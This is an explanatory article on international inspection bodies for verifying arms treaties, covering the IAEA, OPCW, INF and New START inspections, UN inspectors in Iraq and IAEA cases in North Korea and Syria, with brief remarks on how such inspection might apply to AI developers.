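# Standing international inspection bodies for verifying treaty compliance

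## What an international inspection body is and where its powers come from

An international inspection body, or inspectorate, sends people into a country to check whether its government is keeping an obligation it owes to other governments. Usually the obligation is not to build, keep or use some kind of weapon. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work for chemical weapons. Neither operation is huge. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), the OPCW has about 100 inspection staff, and the IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

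Inspection is one part of verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research group VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Much of that information comes from states' declarations, satellite images and sensors. Inspectors on the ground matter most when those sources conflict or when one state accuses another of a violation. Whether a small body can investigate such cases depends on what its inspectors may see, who controls them and how soon they arrive.

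### Where the right to inspect comes from

No inspectorate has a general right to enter a country. Treaties bind the states that join them, and UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a verification system cannot legally check a state that has not joined. Under the UN's 1991 declaration on fact-finding, a UN mission also needs the prior consent of the state it visits, subject to the relevant provisions of the UN Charter.

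That reference to the Charter leaves room for the Security Council, the only UN organ that can make binding, enforceable decisions. The Council can order a state to disarm and send inspectors to check that it does. By 2003 it had created two inspectorates this way, both for Iraq. Imposed inspection still needs political support. *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that the earlier inspectorate ended after the Council was no longer united in supporting it. A fact-finding mission from the General Assembly is weaker still, since states have no duty to cooperate with one.

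Many arms treaties provide for no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection procedure and has states consult each other about suspected violations. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulate.

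However broad their powers, inspectors only establish facts, and governments decide how to respond. In a treaty with many members, the decision usually falls to an executive body of member states, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors. Treaties between two states tend to use a joint commission that meets in private. Such a commission can deadlock because its only members are the accuser and the accused. The aggrieved state must then act alone, if necessary by leaving the treaty. A Carnegie Endowment commentary on nuclear abolition observes that governments find it hard to agree even when the evidence is overwhelming, and that enforcement becomes patchy when the evidence is ambiguous, "as every potential violator knows". The most useful thing an inspectorate can provide is therefore evidence that leaves little room for a second interpretation.

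### Three kinds of inspector

Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort inspectors by the organisation they come from. In party-on-party inspection, treaty members send their own officials to inspect each other. Some treaties instead create a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. Others rely on an existing organisation, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does with the IAEA, founded in 1957.

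One example of party-on-party inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Each side could post up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the first 24 Americans began work on 2 July 1988 at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

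American inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the SS-20, which the plant had assembled and the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which the plant continued to assemble and the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, scan it to find the dimensions of the missile inside, and eight times a year choose a canister to look into with its cap off. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the X-ray equipment had a fixed resolution that was high enough to identify the type of missile but too low to reveal its design.

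This is an early form of what negotiators now call managed access, in which rules let inspectors answer their question while the host covers or withholds unrelated secrets. The Americans could tell whether SS-20s were leaving Votkinsk while learning very little about how Soviet engineers built missiles. The arrangement worked in a case where the question was very exact and inspectors were permanently at the gate. A joint Special Verification Commission in Geneva, rather than the inspectors, settled disagreements between the two sides over procedure. The Federation of American Scientists lists the two plants among the commission's main topics in its first 18 months. The monitoring ran for almost the full term, ending on 31 May 2001 according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department.

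New START, the US-Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011, used visiting inspectors instead of resident ones. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) gives each side's quota as 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both countries used all 18 in the first year and exchanged about 1,800 notifications of movements and other changes.

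The arrangement broke down during the war in Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives Moscow's explanation that Western sanctions had blocked flights carrying Russian inspectors and caused trouble over visas and payments, so that only the Americans could still inspect. Whether or not that explanation is accurate, it reflects the principle of party-on-party inspection, in which each side opens its bases because the other does. Russia suspended its participation altogether in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) describes the verification system as largely dormant from then on, although both governments said they were keeping to the numerical limits.

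New START expired on 5 February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that negotiators had agreed that week on the need to start new talks quickly, and that Washington was pressing for a framework that included China, which Beijing refused to join. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, an unnamed source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that Russia and the United States were not holding talks on the subject.

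Each country still had its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence for checking on other states, known as national technical means. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow gave these a legal basis. New START provided for their use and barred either side from interfering with them (US State Department, 2010). The earlier START treaties went further and required each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request, so that the other could count what was inside by satellite.

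Few states own spy satellites or high-altitude surveillance aircraft, so an international inspectorate may have to rely on those that do. The United States gave the first Iraq commission satellite photographs and the use of a U-2 spy plane, which greatly extended what the commission could see. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that an inspectorate may compromise its impartiality if it comes to depend on one or a few countries for its information.

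### What the Uppsala data show

The Alva Myrdal Centre also maintains a dataset of verification mechanisms, the separate procedures in treaties for checking compliance. In April 2026 it opened the data to teams of arms control specialists and students who wanted to know what the history might offer for governing AI. Two of the resulting write-ups use the same 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015 but differ on how many agreements these come from. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) gives 31, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by a third team, also uses 31. The counts below are of mechanisms, so the discrepancy does not affect them.

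Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, 58 are party-on-party. Of the 38 in agreements with more members, 53% are party-on-party, 26% use a body that the treaty created and 21% use an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the reason for this difference is partly practical. Two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but a treaty with 100 members contains 4,950 pairs of countries, and nobody could coordinate that many mutual inspections. They also argue that other governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

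Chennery and colleagues count 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, in which one state's suspicion of another triggers the check. Institutional bodies carry out nine of these 13, but only 21% of all the mechanisms in the dataset. It seems plausible that governments turn to an institution specifically when there is an accusation to settle, since a finding by the accuser's own officials will persuade nobody else. The numbers are not enough to establish this, because 13 is a very small sample and challenge procedures cluster in multilateral treaties, where institutions are common anyway. The dataset also counts provisions rather than their use, so a procedure that no state has ever invoked counts the same as one in regular use.

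The data also suggest that institutional inspectors tend to have access to whole areas, while party-on-party inspectors examine particular items more closely, as at Votkinsk. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the party-on-party rate, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count.

### Who is ready to go, and what sends them

A standing body exists before anyone alleges a violation. In its strongest form, it has full-time inspectors who have trained together, use common equipment and can leave when ordered. A cheaper option is a roster of trained experts who keep their ordinary jobs until a mission needs them. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that these experts may have other commitments when they are called. At the other extreme, an organisation assembles a team after the alleged violation, often as a fact-finding mission, when the accusation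 is already public and other ways of resolving it have failed. A commission can be called "standing" because it has permanent members and regular meetings, yet have no investigators of its own to send.

Most inspections are routine and involve no accusation. In a routine inspection, inspectors check a site that the state has declared, either on a schedule or at random times. Random timing makes it harder for a cheating state to prepare and lets an inspectorate deter cheating just as well with fewer visits.

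Some treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, let a member request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of a violation. The inspection comes at short notice and can cover any site, declared or not. Treaties normally give a body of member states some say over whether it goes ahead. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection proceeds unless that body votes to stop it, while under a "green light" rule it proceeds only if the body votes in favour. A suspected state can escape inspection much more easily under a green light rule if it has friends on the body, because they need only withhold their votes. To deter malicious requests, some treaties make the requesting state pay for an unjustified inspection. Writing in 2003, UNIDIR and VERTIC found no such abuse and very few challenge inspections overall.

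### Access, neutrality and speed

Three tests allow a comparison between bodies as different as a missile-plant gate crew and a panel of lawyers.

Access means which places, people and records the inspectors can reach. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had access to the perimeter and the railcars but not the workshops. Actual access can also differ from what the rules allow, because a host has many chances to delay a team even where it has no right to refuse it entry.

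Neutrality depends on who selects, pays and directs the inspectors. Inspections that treaty parties carry out on each other are not neutral. This hardly mattered for the INF Treaty, because each government only needed to satisfy itself that the other was complying, but it matters a great deal when other countries have to act on the findings. Formal neutrality is also rarely complete, because many treaties let the inspected state object to individual inspectors, and some let it refuse inspectors of particular nationalities.

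Speed here means the time from the first suspicion to the first secured evidence, such as a sealed sample or a copied file, not to the inspectors' arrival at the airport. For a challenge inspection, this includes the time needed to approve the request, travel, enter the site and set up equipment. Resident inspectors can cut this time to almost nothing, but only for what they observe directly.

The tests can conflict. For example, a vote by member governments before each inspection protects the accused state from a malicious request, but it also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence.

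### The objects of inspection in AI

At a company that develops AI, inspectors would examine files and machines more than stockpiles. The central file holds the model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. The weights are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights. It uses many chips for hours to months, usually in a data centre, a building that houses large numbers of computers with their power supply and cooling. People measure a training run's size in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it performs.

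Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who propose an AI treaty organisation, see a difficulty that chemical inspectors face to a lesser degree. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. An inspector who finds the chips therefore still has to learn what they were used for. Much of that information is in the logs, a computer system's own records of what ran, when, and on whose instruction. But an operator can set a system to delete its logs after a few days, and an intruder can alter them.

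## United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Security Council's two inspectorates for Iraq dealt with the same government and largely the same questions, but they were staffed differently. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked from 1991 to 1999 with experts on loan from governments. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it, employed its own staff and lasted until 2007. Comparing the two is useful but imperfect, because Iraq had a great deal to hide in 1991 and, as it turned out, almost nothing by 2002.

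### The mandate of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, without needing a vote of member governments. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), no earlier international inspection regime also had the authority to destroy the weapons it found.

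The Security Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's director general, who set up a separate Iraq Action Team. The team could visit an undeclared site only after UNSCOM had designated it. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM for its first six years, explains in his article for SIPRI that the Council wanted its own organ to be responsible for designating sites because this step so closely affected Iraqi sovereignty. The Action Team found uranium enrichment and plutonium work that the IAEA's routine inspections had missed, so the agency tightened those inspections.

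Resolution 687 also kept the ban on buying Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything the weapons clauses required. Iraq therefore had a strong financial reason to satisfy the inspectors, or at least to appear to.

Many Council members and inspectors expected the job to take about a year, according to UNMOVIC's later history of the inspections. For such a short job, it made sense to borrow staff from governments, which had specialists they could send at once. There was no international corps of chemical or biological inspectors, and the OPCW did not yet exist because governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay, 2004) repeats an estimate that about 3,000 people served with UNSCOM over eight years. Trevor Findlay, a verification researcher, became one of the main advocates of a permanent successor.

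### Four days in a car park

In May 1991 Iraq agreed to let UNSCOM's staff and equipment enter and leave the country freely. A month later, inspectors arrived at Fallujah without notice and demanded access. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from a group of vehicles, according to a White House chronology. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraq's ambassador to the UN complained that some inspectors were behaving like a colonial power. Inspectors nevertheless found calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, at Fallujah that summer.

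The largest confrontation of the year came in late September, when an IAEA team in Baghdad found a large collection of papers on Iraq's effort to build a nuclear weapon. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraqi officials confiscated one set of documents, the inspectors refused to hand over a second, and Iraq refused to let them leave with it. The team spent four days in the car park of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, surrounded by armed guards. Iraq let the inspectors leave after the president of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement action. They kept 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. An IAEA spokesman said the papers proved for the first time that Iraq had been researching triggers for nuclear weapons.

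The inspectors had the same legal right to the documents on the first day as on the fourth. Iraq changed its mind because it faced the prospect of force from a Security Council that was then united.

The episode also did lasting damage. For the first two days of the siege, the inspectors briefed the US State Department on the documents by satellite telephone. When UN officials in New York found out, they ordered the inspectors to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). Ekéus called the briefings perhaps understandable in the circumstances, "but that is not the procedure". Of the 44 inspectors, 27 were American, including the leader, David Kay. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had already told reporters that the team wanted the papers for the CIA. Kay denied any link to the agency. The UN apologised, but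 the briefings gave Iraq one true fact to support an accusation it repeated for years. In 1992 it called two more American team leaders CIA agents in disguise.

### What UNSCOM found and how it ended

UNSCOM destroyed far more than expected. UN News' *Iraq* lists the destruction of missiles and launchers, chemical munitions, a chemical weapons complex, tons of warfare agents and a germ warfare complex.

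Iraq's offensive biological programme took the longest to expose, and for four years Iraq denied that it had ever had one. Tim Trevan, who worked for UNSCOM, later wrote that by April 1994 the accounts of Iraq's biological capabilities had become "a complete muddle" (quoted in CBW Events). UNSCOM made progress mainly through trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported much more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but said it had never put them into weapons.

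In August 1995, a month after Iraq first admitted to having a biological weapons programme, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to boxes of documents on a farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. UNSCOM had the main production plant, Al Hakam, demolished in 1996. The defection often gets credit for the whole discovery, but Iraq's first admission came before it. Even with the right to go anywhere, inspectors had needed four years, foreign sales records and a defector to learn about a programme that could be hidden inside ordinary-looking laboratories.

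UNSCOM's position weakened after this. According to UNMOVIC's history, Council members increasingly disagreed over Iraq, and Iraq exploited their differences. In February 1998, after a crisis over eight presidential sites, the UN Secretary-General signed a memorandum with Iraq that set special procedures for those sites. The memorandum, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, required senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors, which made surprise inspections much harder. The inspectors left that December, hours before the United States and Britain began several days of air strikes over Iraq's failure to cooperate.

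American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. This use was difficult to keep separate from inspection because the Iraqi security units that concealed weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find hidden documents could help an air force locate him. UNSCOM also relied heavily on American help. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that UNSCOM could manage without American inspectors but not without the American U-2 flights.

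The reports made Iraq's allegation credible to governments that had dismissed it. Iraq had been making the allegation long before the reports appeared, and had used it in 1997 as grounds for expelling American inspectors. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq by the time of the reports. They never returned, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

### What the Council changed

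Findlay describes UNMOVIC's design in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. The Security Council drew on the advice of a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. Inspectors would now be UN civil servants, partly to make it harder for governments to plant intelligence agents in the teams. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC took over most of the training from member states and added lessons on Iraqi history and culture, because critics had accused UNSCOM of insensitivity. Hans Blix, a former director general of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC, and a college of 16 commissioners advised him on policy.

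Blix also promised that intelligence would pass only from national services to UNMOVIC. Inspectors still depended on what governments chose to give them. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* argues that governments will never share everything, because doing so could expose their agencies' sources and methods, and suggests that they instead use their intelligence to point inspectors towards suspicious sites. Inspectors can check such a tip themselves, so the government does not have to persuade anyone that its secret source is reliable.

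These rules could not stop an individual inspector from reporting to their own government, but they did end the arrangement under which an inspector's salary and next promotion depended on a foreign ministry or an army. They may also have reduced the inspectors' expertise, because most people who know how to build a missile or a bomb work for governments. In his SIPRI article, Ekéus still recommends UNSCOM's practice of recruiting experienced weapons scientists alongside people with operational training.

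Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for three years. Blix's staff spent the time choosing priority sites, analysing UNSCOM's archive and building a roster of trained inspectors. By November 2003 the roster held 350 people from 55 countries, according to Findlay.

### 111 days of inspections

On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, threatening Iraq with enforcement if it did not comply. American forces were gathering in the region at the time. UNMOVIC's first inspectors reached Baghdad in under three weeks, and inspections ran from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003.

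In those 111 days UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to Findlay's Arms Control Association article. A quarterly report by UNMOVIC (2005) gives the same number of sites. Missile teams made 219 of the inspections, biological teams 205, chemical teams 161 and mixed teams 146. Teams typically had eight people but ranged from two to 40. The IAEA made a further 237 inspections at 148 sites.

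Iraq never refused UNMOVIC entry to a site. Two months into the work, the Sanctions and Security Research Project noted that even the presidential palaces were open to inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix told the Council on 7 March that his teams could inspect sites throughout the country without notice. But Iraq obstructed attempts to interview scientists without official minders present, and it delayed permission for surveillance flights. UNMOVIC reached only seven sites in the southern third of Iraq because it had not yet opened an office in Basra.

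The inspectors found no stockpiles or active programmes. They did find that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and they destroyed dozens before they left.

Findlay concludes that UNMOVIC "succeeded in verifying that Iraq had essentially disarmed", but UNMOVIC claimed less at the time. Its *Twelfth Quarterly Report* (2003), completed three weeks before the invasion, called the disarmament results very limited so far. Blix had a list of at least 100 questions that Iraq had not answered, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX. According to UNMOVIC's May 2003 report, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the list of unresolved issues.

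Much of this uncertainty dated from 1991, when Iraq destroyed a large part of its arsenal before inspectors arrived to watch. If a government says it has destroyed a ton of nerve agent but cannot prove it, the accounts show the same gap whether the agent was destroyed or hidden. On 14 February 2003, according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary, Blix told the Council that the missing items might not exist but that Iraq had to supply the evidence.

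After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with relatively free access for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC had, and it did not overturn UNMOVIC's findings. According to Ekéus, it also concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had finished disarming Iraq by 1997. Ekéus ran UNSCOM for most of that period, so he is not a neutral judge of its work, but the American and British governments also admitted that they had been wrong about the weapons. UNMOVIC's evidence was therefore better than that of the intelligence services, although its reports did not clear Iraq.

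*Weapons of Terror* (2006), the report of an international commission that Blix chaired after leaving the UN, concludes from this that inspectors can rarely prove that something does not exist. They can state how much uncertainty remains, and governments must then decide how much they can tolerate. The governments that went to war in 2003 gave little weight to the inspectors' reports and relied on their own intelligence agencies.

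According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British official warned colleagues in 2003 that any discovery of weapons by the occupying forces would be much more convincing if a laboratory outside Britain and the United States verified it. He wanted UNMOVIC or a successor to return to Iraq eventually, but thought American aversion to the UN ruled this out in the near term.

### The proposal to keep the inspectors

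The idea of a permanent UN verification body predated UNMOVIC. Dorn (1990), in *The Case for a United Nations Verification Agency*, proposed an agency to verify most multilateral arms treaties. In *U.N. Should Verify Treaties*, Dorn adds that a government could ask such an agency to investigate a suspicion without revealing how its own satellites or spies had raised it. A committee led by the former US national security adviser McGeorge Bundy made a similar proposal in 1995.

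After UNMOVIC withdrew from Iraq, it cost about $12 million a year, according to Findlay's Arms Control Association article. This paid for 60 headquarters staff, a roster of 383 experts (33 of whom also worked at headquarters) and arrangements with 11 laboratories. In 2005 Findlay's research centre in Canada called on the UN to turn this capacity into a standing verification body. The body described in his article would cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, brief the Security Council between crises, and investigate when the Council or the Secretary-General asked. It would also absorb the Secretary-General's existing mechanism for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks, which Findlay called largely moribund.

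*Weapons of Terror*, the report of Blix's commission, recommended a small unit under the Security Council. Its core of professional inspectors would keep a roster of others trained and assemble teams from it on request. The commission thought it impractical to duplicate the IAEA and the OPCW, which already had inspectors for nuclear and chemical weapons. The obvious gaps were biological weapons and missiles, which had no international inspectorate.

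Estimates of the staff required varied widely. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian who sat on UNMOVIC's college of commissioners, proposed a core of 276. The biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg thought 30 to 35 weapons experts and fewer than 20 support staff would be enough. Findlay, who reports both figures, favoured the smaller model. World Politics Review's *U.N.'s Decision to Dissolve UNMOVIC is a Mistake* put the cost of a small standing cell at under $10 million a year. These estimates cover only readiness, and a mission on the scale of 2002, with helicopters, field offices and a hundred or more inspectors in the country, would cost extra.

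Findlay set out many of the difficulties in 2004. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, and that money would run out. If the UN paid for a successor from its regular budget, the General Assembly's finance committees would control it, and developing countries might cut spending on inspections that they feared would target them. He suggested an endowment from wealthy governments and foundations instead. If the inspectors were placed under the Secretary-General, that office could lose its reputation for impartiality. Missiles posed a legal problem because no treaty limited their range for states in general, and the 150-kilometre limit applied only to Iraq.

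The most important opponent was the United States, which wanted to close UNMOVIC, while France and Russia wanted to keep its expertise in some form. Any change needed a new resolution, which each permanent member could veto, so UNMOVIC continued for four years without access to Iraq. The United States and Britain had told the Council that they would complete Iraq's disarmament themselves. Their search had ended without finding stockpiles, and by 2007 it was hard to justify spending Iraq's oil money on further inspections. The Council voted to dissolve UNMOVIC on 29 June 2007, and the last staff contracts expired on 10 July.

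That year, Richard Butler, who had led UNSCOM after Ekéus, argued that the closure was a chance to create a standing office, but the Council did not create one. UNMOVIC disposed of its equipment, and the UN closed its sensitive archives for 60 years, with earlier access decided case by case. When the Secretary-General needed inspectors for Syria in 2013, he had to assemble a team for the purpose.

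### How much depended on force

UNMOVIC's inspectors were at work within three weeks of Resolution 1441, which is very fast for an organisation that had never carried out an inspection. But by then Iraq had gone almost four years without intrusive inspections, since UNSCOM's departure. A trained roster could shorten the time between a resolution and the first inspections, but it had no effect on that longer gap.

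Sanctions were in force throughout those four years, but they were not enough to get the inspectors back in. Iraq gave way when the Council was unanimous and an army was assembling nearby. Because both happened at once, their effects cannot be separated in this case. UNMOVIC's own history describes military, political and economic pressure as crucial to the inspections. But UNMOVIC had to leave after 111 days because the governments whose troops had been putting pressure on Iraq decided to invade.

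Iraq had lost a war, could not sell its oil freely, and had no veto in the Security Council, and few states will be in that position. The Council could not impose a comparable inspectorate on any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Inspectors in those two countries would need an invitation or a treaty that both governments found worth keeping.

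UNMOVIC's staffing rules and its one-way rule on intelligence do not depend on coercion, and another inspectorate could easily adopt them. Its speed would be harder to copy, because Blix's staff had three years to prepare for a single country, with a list of sites and eight years of UNSCOM's files to work from. A permanent body with a worldwide remit would often start with much less.

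## Nuclear inspectors in North Korea and Iran

Unlike the Iraq commissions, the IAEA has a permanent staff, its own laboratories and agreements that most of the world's governments have signed. Proposals for an international AI agency often use it as their model. But its agreements are not backed by ceasefire terms, and its inspectors can go only where the host government lets them. North Korea in 1993 and Iran since 2025 show how much the agency can still learn when a government refuses access.

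### Three levels of access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires every other member to accept the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards. Under the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), each government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Its expected total is the last physical count plus what has arrived minus what has left. Inspectors compare this total with a new count. They call any gap "material unaccounted for", and small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact.

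Routine inspections under this agreement are limited to examining the accounts and visiting "strategic points", places chosen in advance because measurements there show how material flows through a plant. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice for plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Elsewhere they must give a week's notice, although they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement allows an average of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. To protect commercial secrets, a government can ask the agency to read sensitive design documents on the government's own premises, and to draw a boundary around a confidential process and measure only what enters and leaves.

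A special inspection can go beyond the strategic points. The IAEA may ask for one if the government's information and explanations are "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. The agreement sets no deadline in hours. The two sides must first consult, and inspectors get the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question goes to the 35-country Board of Governors and possibly to arbitration. The Board can avoid waiting for arbitration by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on the government to grant it at once. If the government still refuses, the Board can find that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of material and report the case to the UN Security Council.

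The third level, complementary access, comes from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997 after its routine inspections had missed Iraq's weapons programme. Governments choose whether to sign it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors can use complementary access to check for undeclared nuclear material or to resolve inconsistencies in what a government has told them. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours for a place on a nuclear site where they are already doing a routine inspection or checking the plant's design. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances.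 The protocol also provides for managed access to protect trade secrets.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and must be chemically extracted before it can be used in a bomb. North Korea's extraction plant was at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang.

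IAEA teams made six visits over the next nine months. They wiped surfaces inside the plant and took samples of plutonium and waste, some of which American laboratories analysed. The laboratories could estimate when North Korea had extracted the plutonium by measuring how much americium-241 had built up in it. Extraction removes the americium, and more then forms as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14 years. The Yongbyon samples indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just once. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

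North Korea's declaration was therefore false, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste from the plant might have settled this, and American satellite photographs showed two sites near Yongbyon that seemed to hold such waste. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board looked at the satellite photographs in a closed session and on 25 February declared access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which no country had done before. It complained about US-South Korean military exercises and about the IAEA's use of American intelligence.

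The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and mixed them up, even though the IAEA had asked to set some aside to reconstruct the reactor's history. A deal with Washington that October froze the plants under IAEA monitoring but put off the disputed inspections for years, and they never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

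Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration in less than a year, using a few visits and some very small samples. They did not depend on a defector or on the country having lost a war. The legal procedure then took 16 days from formal request to Board decision, which is quick for a body of 35 governments. But the Board could only call on North Korea to open the sites, and the Security Council did little more.

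### Why special inspections are rare

Apart from North Korea, the IAEA has used the special inspection procedure only once, in Romania in 1992. A new government there invited inspectors to examine undeclared plutonium work by the Ceaușescu regime, so the agency had nothing to enforce.

One reason is that a request amounts to an accusation. The agency has to tell the government that its explanations are inadequate, and the consultations then give the government time to prepare. North Korea's reaction also made the procedure look dangerous, since a request might drive a country out of the treaty and leave the IAEA with no access. Once the Additional Protocol existed, inspectors could also visit undeclared places in many countries without accusing anyone.

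The last explanation does not cover countries without the protocol, such as Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and Syria soon cleared the ruins and built over them. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. It then refused further visits. The IAEA had good grounds for requesting a special inspection but did not request one. In 2011 the Board concluded that Syria had probably built an undeclared reactor and reported the matter to the Security Council, which took no action. A request for a special inspection might have failed too, but each time the agency decides against making one, the next request seems more drastic.

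### Uranium particles at cleaned and rebuilt sites

The IAEA adopted environmental sampling widely after its experience in Iraq and North Korea. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths, or collect soil and dust. Laboratories then look for uranium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the proportions of their isotopes to determine whether the uranium is natural or enriched, and by how much. Work with uranium spreads particles into cracks, drains and ventilation ducts, and removing all of them is very difficult.

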